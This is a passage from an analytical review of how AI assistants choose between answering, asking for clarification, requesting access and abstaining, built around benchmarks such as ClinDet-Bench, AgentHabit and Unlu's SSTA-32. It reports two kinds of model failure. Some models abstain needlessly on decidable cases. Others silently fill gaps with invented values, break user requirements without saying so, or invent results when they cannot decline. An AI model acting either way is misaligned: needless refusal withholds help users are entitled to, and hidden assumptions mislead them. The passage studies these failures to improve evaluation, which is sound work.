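"False abstention" is therefore a harsh name for some of these replies. A model that doesn't know an Arctic finding can't tell whether the correct answer is on the list, so it may reasonably abstain in both versions. A small difference between the versions can result from a lack of knowledge as much as from poor judgment. The questions may also contain errors, because language models wrote and checked them, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

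The difference can be much larger when the model can notice that something is missing without knowing the answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the data from scientific tasks and offered the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer." Claude Opus 5.5 chose this option 59% of the time when the data were removed and never when they were present. When the option wasn't offered, the model still gave the original correct answer 85% of the time after the data were removed, even though the information it had received no longer supported that answer.

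### When missing information doesn't matter

Some questions have a well-supported answer even though information is missing. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognize such questions, with 16 scoring systems that doctors use to make decisions. One of these, CHADS2, estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives 2 points for an earlier stroke and 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

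Suppose a 65-year-old patient has had a stroke, but the notes have no information on heart failure, blood pressure or diabetes. The score could be from 2 to 5, so the patient is at high risk whatever the missing facts are. If the stroke history is also missing, the score could be from 0 to 5, and the notes aren't enough to tell whether the risk is high.

In general, let *S*min and *S*max be the lowest and highest scores that the known facts allow, and let *T* be the threshold. The correct response is:

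- "Met" if *S*min ≥ *T*;
- "Not met" if *S*max < *T*;
- "Unable to determine" if *S*min < *T* ≤ *S*max.

Of the benchmark's 188 cases, 64 have complete information, 60 have incomplete information that is still sufficient for a decision, and 64 have insufficient information. Watanabe and colleagues tested each model only on scoring systems that it could explain correctly, so that ignorance of the rules would not affect the results. The table shows the share of correct responses from five of the eight models with the simplest prompt.

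| Model | Complete | Incomplete but sufficient | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 90% | 9% |
| o3-pro | 100% | 97% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 98% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 95% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 58% |

Answering too soon was the more common error, but models also abstained needlessly. GPT-4o got 29% of the incomplete but sufficient cases wrong. A test with only complete and insufficient cases would have missed this problem, because a model could have passed it by abstaining whenever a fact was missing.

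Watanabe and colleagues examined 245 wrong responses from models that reasoned step by step. In 76% of them, the model filled a gap with a plausible value, usually by assuming that a condition the notes didn't mention was absent. In another 17%, the model responded to the gap by either declaring the score impossible to determine or choosing the more severe result as a precaution.

Strongly worded instructions to avoid mistakes made models choose "Unable to determine" more often, including in cases they could have decided. Showing them how to calculate the lowest and highest possible scores, with three worked examples, was much more effective. All eight models then got between 88% and 98% right in both kinds of incomplete case. The models could evidently do the calculation, but they rarely did so without being shown how.

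A single physician wrote and checked all the cases, and the rule that an unmentioned condition might be present is stricter than how people ordinarily read notes. Doctors don't always write down every condition a patient lacks, so a model that assumes unmentioned conditions are absent may be following a common convention. That assumption would still be dangerous when the notes come from a patient who doesn't know which facts matter.

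A missing fact therefore justifies abstaining only if it could change the answer. Suppose the office worker's table of travel expenses lacks the last week of June, and the worker asks whether travel went over its $5,000 budget. If the recorded expenses already total $6,200, the answer is yes, barring refunds, and the assistant should say so. If the worker asks for the exact total, the missing week matters, but the assistant can still report that the total is at least $6,200.

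## Choosing when several responses are defensible

An assistant that reports a June total of "at least $6,200" has given a partial answer, which falls between answering fully and abstaining. Many requests allow this kind of reply. More than one element may be missing, or the assistant may be able to guess, probably correctly. In such cases, the definitions of the four responses don't determine what the assistant should do.

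### One request with two gaps

Suppose the worker asks the assistant to email Anna the June travel total, but the address book has two Annas and the assistant has no access to the mail account. The assistant has to ask which Anna the worker means and also request access, and asking in the wrong order can waste the worker's effort.

Unlu excluded such requests from the test, which allows only one main blocker per request. Order still matters for the study's checklist prompt, which has the model check for gaps in intent, then support, then evidence, and respond to the first one it finds. On the request with two gaps, an assistant following this order would ask about Anna first.

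| What the assistant does | If the worker can connect the account | If the company forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about Anna, then about the account | Two interruptions | The worker has answered a question for nothing |
| Asks for the account, then about Anna | Two interruptions | The worker finds this out at once |
| Asks about both in one message | One interruption | The worker can ignore the question about Anna |

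Checking the evidence last can waste even more effort. If the table stops in May and the worker has ruled out other sources, they might specify which Anna they mean and connect the account, only to learn that there is no June figure to send.

The reverse order (evidence, then support, then intent) avoids this problem, but the assistant may then request support before it knows what the task requires. "Share the report with Anna" might mean sending an email or giving her access to a shared folder. If the assistant asks for access to the mail account first, it might get a permission it doesn't need. It should therefore ask about intent first when the answer determines which tool or source to use.

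The choice is much easier if the assistant looks for every kind of gap before it replies. It can read the table, the address book and the tool list without involving the user. If it finds a gap that nobody can fill, it should report that and ask for nothing. Otherwise it can combine its requests in one message: "I don't have access to your mail account, and your administrator may need to approve it. Did you mean Anna in accounting or Anna at the client? The message is below if you would rather send it yourself."

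In a similar example from OpenAI (2025), a user asks the assistant to plan a business trip to London and book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant sends one message that lists the dates, the hotel area, a preference for non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections. The user never mentioned a budget or non-stop flights. Listing both assumptions together takes less of the user's time than asking about each one.

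### An expected-value comparison

When a guess is available, the assistant has to weigh the chance of being right against the harm of being wrong. The following comparison is an illustration with invented numbers, in which completing the request correctly is worth 1:

- Abstaining is worth 0.
- Answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, where *p* is the chance that the guess is right and *L* is the loss if it is wrong.
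- Asking the user is worth *r* − *c*, where *r* is the chance that the question unblocks the task and *c* is its cost.
- Requesting support is worth *s* − *d*, where *s* is the chance that the grant unblocks the task and *d* is its cost.

Suppose the assistant can send email but doesn't know which Anna the worker means. A guess has an even chance of being right, and sending internal figures to the wrong Anna would do three times as much harm as a correct email does good. The worker is at their desk and will probably answer a question. The assistant could also request access to old messages, which might show who received last month's total, but the worker may refuse or the messages may not help. The numbers are *p* = 0.5, *L* = 3, *r* = 0.9, *c* = 0.2, *s* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.4.

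| Situation | Answer | Ask | Request support | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker is available | −1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0 | Ask |
| The worker is away (*r* = 0.1) | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | Abstain |
| A good guess and a small loss (*p* = 0.95, *L* = 1) | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0 | Answer |

The last row might describe an assistant that only has to draft the message and knows that the total usually goes to the Anna in accounting. The worker could easily correct a wrong name before sending the message.

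The same formulas give the confidence the assistant needs before it acts. Answering is better than abstaining when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*), and better than asking when *p* is above (*L* + *r* − *c*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 3 and the worker available, these thresholds are 75% and 92.5%. With *L* = 1, they fall to 50% and 85%. At either value of *L*, an assistant that always answered at 80% confidence would therefore be right to send the email when the worker is away, but should ask first when the worker is available.

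The comparison makes several assumptions:

- The assistant knows all of these probabilities and costs, and can measure the costs on one scale.
- It gets one attempt, so it cannot ask a question and then request support.
- A useful reply always leads to a correct result, and a question that fails still costs the user *c*.
- Abstaining has no value or cost, although a good explanation can help the user and a needless abstention can annoy them.

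The one-attempt assumption fails when the assistant lacks both a detail and a tool, because neither request alone would unblock the task. If the two requests succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting both the detail and the tool is *rs*. Requesting support first has an expected cost of *d* + *sc*, because the assistant asks the question only if the user grants the support. Asking the question first has an expected cost of *c* + *rd*.

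Using the first row's numbers, the cost is 0.46 if the assistant requests support first and 0.56 if it asks the question first. Both exceed the chance of finishing, 0.27, so the assistant should explain the obstacles instead of making either request. If the user would almost certainly connect the account (*s* = 0.9), the chance of finishing rises to 0.81, and the costs are 0.58 for support first and 0.56 for the question first. Either order is then worthwhile, but asking the question first has a slightly lower cost. In general, the assistant should start with the request that has the lower cost relative to its chance of failing, because if that request fails, the user doesn't have to deal with the other one.

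#### Where the approach comes from

Eric Horvitz made this kind of comparison in his 1999 work on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the user or the software can take the next step. His LookOut program read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and on how harmful a mistake would be, it could open the calendar, ask the user, or do nothing.

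Unlu relates the four-way choice to metareasoning, a theory that treats further thinking as an action that is worthwhile only if it could lead to a better decision. The same test can apply to asking a question or opening another file.

ClarifyBench, a 2025 test of clarification before tool calls, uses a measure called the expected value of perfect information. This is the best result an assistant can expect if it learns the missing fact before choosing, minus the best it can expect without that fact. In the first row of the illustration, an assistant that learned which Anna the worker meant could get the full value of 1. Without that knowledge, the best it could do on its own is 0, by abstaining, so the information is worth up to 1. For the draft in the last row, guessing is already worth 0.9, so the information could add only 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 penalty for asking.

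### Replies between the four

An assistant can often improve its options instead of choosing among the four as they stand.

The model can answer under a stated assumption, as in "Q2 revenue was $95,000, assuming you meant net." This reduces the loss if the guess is wrong. If *p* is still 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.5, answering has an expected value of 0.25. Asking is better if the user is available, but if the user is away, a conditional answer is better than abstaining. The model should state the assumption next to the result, since the user may copy the figure and overlook a note at the end.

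A model can answer each reading of an ambiguous request, such as by giving both gross and net revenue. This works well when there are few readings and the result is text. Three unclear details with three readings each would produce 27 versions, which is more than a user would want to read. For actions, covering every reading can be worse than guessing. If a user asks the model to email figures to Anna and has two contacts with that name, emailing both guarantees that the wrong person receives them.

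A model that can't complete a whole request can still do part of it. If it is asked to email someone the June total but can't send email, it can calculate the total and write the message. It has to tell the user what is missing. But a partial result may be useless or harmful. Moving half of a company's customer records to a new system, for example, could leave both systems unreliable.

Finally, the assistant can ask and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. It might ask which Anna the worker means, then add up the expenses while it waits. The user then loses less time to the question. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a related feature of GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in ChatGPT in March 2026. The model can show a plan before it finishes, and the user can redirect it while it works. The user doesn't have to respond, but a user who isn't watching may miss the chance to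 correct a wrong assumption.

### How agents handle the choice

The September 2026 study *AgentHabit*, from Seoul National University, measured which of these replies agents use. In one example, a parent asks how to limit a child's tablet use automatically. Claude asks which device the child has, while GPT gives instructions for several devices. Both replies can lead to a good result, so a test of task success might not distinguish them.

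To find such differences, three researchers each spent more than 20 hours reading 408 records of agents working on open-ended tasks, and three language models reviewed the same records. They identified 23 kinds of behavior. One is when an agent asks questions, which may be before its initial answer, after it, both, or never. Others concern how it handles missing information and conflicts between a user's requirements.

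The researchers then gave 86 everyday tasks to 18 models, three times each, for 4,644 attempts in total. A language model played the user, with writing styles and reactions modeled on real conversations. A judge model labeled each attempt with the agent's identity hidden. Its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on about 84% of those the researchers checked.

The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models often filled in missing information without asking or telling the user. For example, a traveler who relies on public transport might book accommodation from a suggested itinerary, then discover that the itinerary assumes they have a car. When requirements conflicted, GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered an alternative that would work, with exceptions among the smaller models. Qwen's models,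 and especially Google's, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear.

These habits were fairly stable. A profile built from only 10% of the tasks matched the same model's profile on the remaining tasks about 80% of the time. Models from one company usually behaved alike, but Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 differed considerably, so the company alone doesn't reliably predict a model's habits.

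Asking a model about its habits isn't reliable either. In the study, 14 models answered a multiple-choice questionnaire about their typical behavior. On average, a model's description matched its most common behavior on 51% of the questions, compared with 33% for random choices. A developer who wants to know whether a model states its assumptions therefore has to observe how it responds to actual requests.

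Prompting had little effect on how two Gemma models handled missing information. For each kind of behavior, the researchers told each model to do what it did least often. When information was missing, the larger model's use of its rarest response rose from 1.6% to 11.6%, while the smaller model's stayed at 1.6%. By contrast, the larger model complied 98% of the time when told to use decorative symbols extensively. Fine-tuning the smaller model on Claude Opus 5's work left its overall profile almost unchanged. The prompts were unusually hard to follow because each asked for something the model almost never did. Other models have asked many more questions after a simple change to their prompt, as the tests with a busy or a helpful user showed.

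The study describes how agents behave but does not rank the behaviors. Its tasks have many acceptable solutions, and the researchers did not measure which replies real users preferred. They note that a parent who wants personal advice may welcome a question about the tablet, but one in a hurry may not.

### What developers ask of their models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI prefers an answer when a safe one is available. If a user's intent is unclear, the assistant should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can," state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. A robust answer works under several readings of the request. The assistant should generally assume the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want, and it should avoid trivial questions. If someone pastes in only an error message, the assistant should try to work out what they want,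 which is probably an explanation.

OpenAI asks for more caution when the assistant can take actions. If the user may have forgotten a "not" or contradicted themselves, the assistant should check before taking a step that could do harm. In one example, a user wants to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The assistant proposes showing a list of the newsletters first and archiving the old emails instead of deleting them. Archiving can be undone, so it limits the harm from a wrong guess, as stating an assumption does in a text reply.

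If the task needs more access or a wider range of actions than the user has agreed to, the assistant should ask the user for approval. OpenAI applies this rule even when the extra action seems to be in the user's interest, but it also warns against limits so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial steps.

OpenAI revised this guidance twice in 2026. In August, according to its release notes, it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits." Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October revision with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in practice. When a request is ambiguous, the model, now called GPT, should cover all the possibilities if it can. It should ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed, and check with users who might not endorse their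 own request on reflection.

The October revision also has a new section on context, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as explaining how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. An assistant that remembers sending earlier totals to the Anna in accounting could use that memory instead of asking which Anna the worker means. But as Mowshowitz reports, the model should not generalize too far from such evidence or let it override the details of the request. If the worker writes "the client needs this," the assistant shouldn't choose the recipient based on last month's email alone.

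OpenAI also limits how far a model may go in predicting what someone wants. In its example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. GPT can say so and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. An assistant that is fairly sure which Anna the worker would choose is making a similar prediction, and the same caution applies if a mistake would be serious.

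Users can now explicitly change the rule that a model should minimize and communicate side effects, such as sent emails and deleted files. It used to be a root-level rule, which nobody could override, but is now a user-level default. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports that Claude Opus judged that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Under guidance based on character, more depends on the model's judgment about whether a question is worth asking. OpenAI also wants models to use more judgment than before. When it announced the October revision, it said that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

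Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models requires a model to fail a task rather than work around rules that block it. Similarly, under the October version of OpenAI's guidance, GPT should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. Under either rule, an assistant barred from sending email should not ask another program to send the message.

Models don't always follow written guidance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec." The guidance also leaves the hardest choices open. Mowshowitz objects that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Almost everyone would ask before emailing one of two Annas at random, but it is harder to say what an assistant should do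 when it is 85% sure which Anna is meant and the worker is in a meeting.

### How much to ask

People use assistants to save time, which is a reason to ask fewer questions. A question interrupts them, and many can correct a draft faster than they can describe what they want in advance. Some missing details don't matter, and others are in the user's files or earlier messages. A model may also get the same benefit from fewer questions, as the comparison of GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tool-use tasks showed.

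Some indirect evidence suggests that users dislike delay. In its release notes, OpenAI says it reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026 after observing that users preferred faster responses. It also says that user feedback was reflected in a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. OpenAI promoted GPT-5.4 as requiring less back and forth. None of this shows how users feel about a useful clarifying question, and a company's account of its own product is weak evidence. Better evidence would come from an experiment in which real users received different replies to the same incomplete request and rated them once immediately and again after using the result. An immediate rating alone would miss problems that users discover later, such as a hotel that can't be reached by bus.

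One reason to ask more often is that users can't correct an assumption they don't know about. Models also tend to guess when they should ask, and their confidence can be too high. Suppose an assistant estimates a 95% chance that it has chosen the right Anna, when the true chance is 50%. With *L* = 3, it would value sending the email at 0.8 and asking at 0.7, so it would send the email, even though the true value of sending is −1. If it made the opposite mistake and asked when its guess was 95% reliable, it would lose only 0.1.

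This asymmetry justifies asking more questions before actions where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. It is much weaker for a text answer, where stating an assumption or giving a second figure protects the user almost as well as a question would, without the wait. Some people also find questions more disruptive than others do, so an assistant can reasonably let users choose how often it checks with them. For example, a worker might tell it to "use your judgment on the wording, but always check the recipient," so that it knows which mistakes matter to them.

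## Testing the four-way choice with matched requests

A user who tells an assistant to always check the recipient has already identified what might be missing from a request. Usually the assistant has to work that out for itself. Unlu's SSTA-32 is a small test of this ability, in which one model responded to 32 requests under several different prompts. It appears to be the only published test that scores all four responses as separate choices, though there are reasons to doubt its results.

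### Eight tasks in four versions

The test has eight families of tasks, on subjects such as sales figures, meetings, notes and code. Each family, such as the requests about the revenue table, has four versions of one base request, one for each state that Unlu defines. Answering, clarifying, requesting support and abstaining are therefore each the correct response to eight of the 32 requests.

Researchers call requests matched when they differ only by a small edit that changes the correct response. Matching keeps a model from scoring well by relying on the topic alone. If a test's unanswerable questions were mostly about the future and its answerable ones about history, a model could score well by abstaining whenever a question mentioned a future date. In a matched family, all four requests share a subject and most of their wording, so the model has to use the edit to choose the correct response.

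Unlu's construction rules keep the four labels distinct. Each blocked version has one main blocker, which the model must be able to recognize before starting work because the test scores only its first response. The definitions of the states also give a way to check each blocked version by repairing it. Clarification alone must make the Clarifiable version solvable, and support alone must make the Support-Blocked version solvable. The Unsupported-Now version must remain unsolvable after either repair. With 24 blocked versions and two possible repairs for each, a reader could check all 48 combinations by hand.

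Larger tests need an automatic check that tasks are infeasible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), a benchmark that makes tasks infeasible by removing tools, compares several reference solutions to each task and removes only tools that were critical in all of them. A review confirmed that the removed tools were critical in 94.7% of the resulting tasks. In most of the others, another tool could do the same job or the request itself revealed what the tool would have returned. An agent would lose credit for correctly completing one of those tasks.

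### Four prompts

The model received the 32 requests under each of four prompts:

- The plain prompt asked it to be a helpful assistant and did not mention blocked requests.
- The action list named and defined the four responses and had the model choose one.
- The confidence prompt gave the list of actions and also had the model state a confidence score.
- The checklist had the model answer four questions before choosing, including whether it had enough support and enough evidence.

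Under every prompt, the model completed all eight requests that it should have completed. The table shows what it did with the other 24.

| Prompt | Correct deferral | Wrong kind of deferral | Premature answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Action list | 22 | 0 | 2 |
| Confidence | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Checklist | 22 | 0 | 2 |

Deferral-type accuracy is the number of correct deferrals divided by 24. It was 46% with the plain prompt, 58% with the confidence prompt, and 92% with each of the other two prompts.

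With the plain prompt, the model asked for clarification on only one of the eight unclear requests. It did much better when it lacked a tool or the evidence, deferring correctly on 10 of those 16 requests. Unlu reports that some of its premature answers were hedged suggestions such as "You could try...", which the scoring counts as answering.

With the confidence prompt, the model typically gave a score of 50 or less when it should have asked for clarification or support. It had therefore detected a problem, but it tended to abstain instead of asking for what it needed. The model abstained correctly on all eight requests that called for it. Unlu describes the result as a uniform shift to abstention, but the model also chose the right response on 6 of the other 16 requests.

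The few errors with the action list and the checklist are mostly debatable. With both prompts, the model failed on a coding request that didn't specify what a function should do with empty input. It made the function return an empty result, and Unlu concedes that a reasonable engineer might do the same. With the action list, the model also reported gross revenue without asking whether the user wanted gross or net, which is a clear mistake. The other error with the checklist was correcting a false premise instead of abstaining, but researchers disagree about that case.

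Unlu also checked whether each correct response contained keywords that showed the right reason. Requiring these keywords lowered the scores only slightly, from 30 to 29 of the 32 requests with the action list and from 19 to 17 with the plain prompt.

### How much one session can show

Unlu concludes that the model could already sort blocked requests and needed only the right vocabulary, which would mean that prompt design limits agents more than reasoning does. The results can't support a conclusion that strong, mainly because of how the model was tested.

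One unnamed model produced all of the responses in a single session that also contained the correct labels, so it could have scored well by copying them. Even without the labels, it could have compared the four versions of a request and identified what had changed, which no assistant can do in ordinary use. Unlu acknowledges the problem and treats the scores with the structured prompts as upper bounds.

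The effect on the plain prompt is harder to predict. The labels might have helped the model there too, or the model might have acted like a careless assistant because that seemed to be expected. The difference between 10 premature answers and 2 could therefore be too large or too small.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a test based on synthetic medical cases, shows how to avoid such leaks. The model must diagnose the patient, ask for more information, or hand the case to a clinician. The researchers withhold the case's identifier, the share of the evidence that is hidden, and any statement about whether the record is complete. The model sees the list of possible questions only after it has decided to ask one. The identifier is withheld because it can give away the correct response. Unlu's coding request, for example, is called "code_t7_clarify."

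The test is also small. A score of 22 out of 24 is consistent with a true rate from about 73% to 99%, so either the action list or the checklist could be better even though they tied. There is stronger evidence that the checklist leads to fewer premature answers than the plain prompt. The two prompts differed on ten requests, and the checklist did better on nine of them. If the prompts were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. However, that calculation treats the requests as independent, and the versions in each family share most of their text.

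The small sample matters most for needless deferral. The model never deferred on a request it could complete, but each prompt was tested on only eight such requests. If a prompt caused needless deferrals 5% of the time, a test of that size would still show none about two times in three.

A rate that low could matter a great deal in practice, because most assistants surely receive a far smaller share of blocked requests than the three quarters in the test. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests are blocked. At the rates in the test, replacing the plain prompt with the action list would reduce premature answers from about 21 to 4. If the list also made the assistant defer on 5% of the other 950 requests, it would add about 48 needless deferrals. Whether the list is worth using would then depend on how much harm the 17 premature answers would have done.

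The confidence prompt offered the same four actions as the action list, but deferral-type accuracy was 34 percentage points lower. This also complicates the conclusion about vocabulary because, if the result holds up, naming the actions isn't enough. Asking the model to express its uncertainty as a single number seems to have distracted it from what was missing.

### Taking an action away

Unlu ran the checklist twice more, each time removing one question together with the action that belongs to it.

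| Version of the checklist | Correct deferral | Wrong kind of deferral | Premature answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22 | 0 | 2 |
| No support question, no "request support" | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| No evidence question, no "abstain" | 15 | 0 | 9 |

Unlu takes the lower scores as evidence that each question is necessary. But once the model could no longer request support, it was certain to fail on all eight Support-Blocked requests, whatever the question contributed. A fair test would remove the question and keep the action. The action list is close to that test because it has all four actions and none of the questions. It scored as well as the full checklist, so there is no sign that the questions matter, though the actions seem to.

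When the model couldn't request support, it abstained on all eight requests that called for it. This was unhelpful, because the user could have granted access, but it didn't present the job as finished. When the model couldn't abstain, it answered all eight Unsupported-Now requests, although it could still have asked a question or requested a newer table. With the full checklist, it had correctly abstained on seven of them.

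A developer who gives a model a fixed set of actions should therefore include a way to decline. A model that can't abstain may invent results, whereas the lack of a "request support" option only makes it less helpful. However, the counts don't measure how bad those eight answers were. A model with no abstain option might use "answer" to tell the user that the table has no Q4 figure, which would be harmless.

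### Evidence from other models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Unlu's test. One would need only 128 replies from each model, covering 32 requests under four prompts. Unlu recommends testing several models, sending each request separately, and using at least 150 requests for finer comparisons. For now, the best evidence comes from tests that resemble parts of Unlu's.

The result for the plain prompt has good independent support. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) gives models psychiatric cases in stages and measures how often they ask for more information at the first stage, when they know least. When they should have asked but the prompt didn't invite them to, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral 3.1 24B asked more than half the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than 10% of the time. Unlu's model asked one time in eight, which is within this range.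 Because the range is so wide, the rate for any single model is weak evidence about models in general.

In the same study, a prompt that explicitly allowed abstention made the models diagnose later, closer to when experts considered the information sufficient. This supports Unlu's broader claim that models defer more appropriately when the prompt gives them that option.

*DiagFlowBench* (2026) gives reason to doubt that better prompts would solve the whole problem. It tests how a model guides an operator through a documented procedure for diagnosing a fault. When the operator reports something the procedure doesn't cover, the model should abstain, but it may pick an unrelated step. The researchers suspected that the ordinary prompt encouraged this by requiring the model to choose a step, so they wrote another prompt that removed the requirement and made abstention the main decision. They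 tried it on the three models that had abstained most reliably.

Even Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the three models, still made some forced choices. The researchers conclude that the models have a bias toward resolving the task that a prompt alone doesn't explain. They also call the remaining errors a lower bound, but that claim is too strong because a different prompt might reduce them further. Still, these models had an explicit option to abstain, as Unlu's did with the action list, and they kept making the same mistake.

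The closest parallel to the tie between the action list and the checklist is in *What Is a Clarification?*, where adding a precise rule to a prompt that already named the responses helped little. So two studies with very different weaknesses suggest that once a prompt names the possible responses, more instructions on how to choose among them add little.

### Why the labels should stay separate

Unlu's most useful contribution may be the scoring. Most tests record only whether the model deferred, which can make a useless assistant look perfect.

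Two imaginary assistants each receive the 24 blocked requests. One replies "I can't" to all of them, while the other chooses the right deferral for 20 and answers the remaining 4 prematurely.

| Assistant | Score if any deferral counts | Score if the type must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "I can't" | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Usually chooses the right deferral | 20 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

If a test counts any deferral as correct, an assistant that never helps anyone ranks first. Adding requests that it should complete would lower its score, since it would refuse those too. But an assistant that completes everything it can and says "I can't" to the rest would still get a perfect score. Only separate labels for each kind of deferral would show that 16 of its 24 users could have removed the obstacle themselves but weren't told how.

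The same thing happens with Unlu's real results. If any deferral counted as correct, the confidence prompt would score highest of the four, with 24 out of 24, and the action list and the checklist would score 22 each. A developer who relied on that score would choose a prompt that turned away ten users who needed only to answer a question or grant access.

Ross and colleagues found a similar effect with tools. One test in the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard checks only whether a model avoids calling a tool when none is suitable. On that test, the specialized model xLAM 7B scored 80% and their preference-trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 78%. On When2Call, which also checks what the model does instead, they scored 31.5 and 52.4 out of 100. The difference is partly because When2Call's tools are closer to what the user needs and the second model had trained on similar questions.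 But xLAM also very rarely said that it couldn't answer, which a test that checks only for tool calls can't detect.

The way researchers average the scores matters too. Qwen 2.5 72B chose the right kind of reply on 49% of When2Call's questions. Its macro-averaged F1, the mean of separate scores for each kind of reply, was only 32.8, partly because the model almost never chose "unable to answer" and so scored close to zero on that reply. Unlu's even split of eight requests per state also keeps a model from scoring well by relying on one kind of reply, because no single response can earn more than a third of the points on blocked requests.

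#### How judge prompts merge the labels

Studies of abstention usually merge the categories in the judge model's instructions. The prompt that Kirichenko and colleagues wrote for AbstentionBench counts clarifying questions as abstentions. It also counts a model as abstaining when it responds to an unsupported request, such as one for an image, by explaining that it works only with text.

The judge then replies only "Yes" or "No". "Which Anna do you mean?", "I don't have access to your mail account" and "The table has no June figures" would all receive a "Yes", so the total doesn't show how many replies were of each kind.

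Tsvilodub and colleagues used the same definition and prompt with minimal changes in September 2026, and *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* adapted them a few months earlier. That paper also uses a second judge, which decides whether the reply shows that the model detected the missing information and gives a short reason for its decision. This distinguishes a model that overlooked the gap from one that noticed it and answered anyway, but it doesn't separate clarifying questions from refusals.

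A single label is reasonable for testing whether models invent answers, which was the purpose of these studies. But a high abstention score does not prove that a model responds well to blocked requests.

### Keyword rules, forced choice and judge models

Separate labels are useful only if the scoring method can distinguish the responses. Researchers have mainly used three methods: searching the model's reply for keywords, making the model choose from a fixed list, and having another model grade the reply.

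Unlu classified replies by searching for keywords. This method is free, always classifies the same reply the same way, and avoids known biases of judge models, such as a preference for longer replies. But a keyword scorer must check phrases in some order, and Unlu's checks for "I cannot" first. It therefore classifies "I cannot access the dashboard, please grant access" as abstaining, although the reply is an ideal example of requesting support.

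This could have lowered the plain prompt's score for deferral type. Only three replies were counted as the wrong kind of deferral, so the corrected score could be no higher than 14 out of 24. The same rule could also count premature answers as abstentions. A reply such as "Q4 revenue was about $110,000, though I cannot be certain" gives an invented figure but contains the phrase that marks an abstention. The other prompts had the model choose a named action, which probably made their replies easier to classify. Some of the apparent benefit of naming the actions may therefore come from easier scoring.

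*AgentHabit* gives its human and model graders a better order of priority. They find the first missing fact that could change the result and look at how the agent first responded to it. They give first priority to a question that pauses the work, then to a question asked while the work continues, and then to an assumption the agent points out. In this order, the request for dashboard access would count as a request. Reversing the order of a keyword search would create new errors, because "I can't do that. Is there anything else you need?" ends with a question whose answer wouldn't help.

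Forced choice removes the need to interpret a reply, but listing the options reminds the model that it can defer. The medical test with three options therefore measures whether a model can recognize the right response in a list, which is easier than thinking of it unprompted. This is the right measure for an agent that must always choose from a fixed menu, but it probably overestimates how well a chatbot that writes freely would respond.

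The order and number of options can also affect a model's choice, so Ross and colleagues used the likelihoods of prewritten replies instead of asking the model to pick a letter. They compared this method with their judge model, GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows macro-averaged F1 for their 8-billion-parameter model. The judge's results are based on a sample of 300 questions.

| Training | Prewritten replies | Judge model |
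|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31.9 | 34.8 |
| Fine-tuning on When2Call | 49.4 | 57.1 |
| Preference training | 52.4 | 66.1 |

Scores from the prewritten replies and the judge nearly agree on the baseline but differ by almost 14 points after preference training, because the trained model had learned particular ways of wording its replies. Preference training improved the model by about 20 points according to the prewritten replies and by 31 points according to the judge's scores. Ross and colleagues recommend the judge for models trained this way, if researchers can afford it.

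Judge models handle varied wording best, but they also make mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues had people label 300 replies, used half of them to refine the judge, and tested it on the rest. The three candidate judges had almost the same accuracy, between 88% and 89%, but different weaknesses. Llama 3.1 8B found 83% of the abstentions and was right about 86% of the replies it marked as abstentions. GPT-4o found only 77% but was right about 96% of those it marked. The researchers chose the small Llama model because it was the cheapest to run. It misjudges about one reply in eight, so a difference of a few points between two models on a small dataset may not mean much.

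Their judge's prompt also includes a label for whether abstention was the correct response to each question. The prompt says that this label may be wrong and instructs the judge to rely mainly on other information. But when the label marks abstention as correct, the judge might still count a vague reply as an abstention, which would make models look better at abstaining than they are. Researchers could easily avoid this by leaving out the label, since the judge doesn't need it to decide whether a reply declines to answer.

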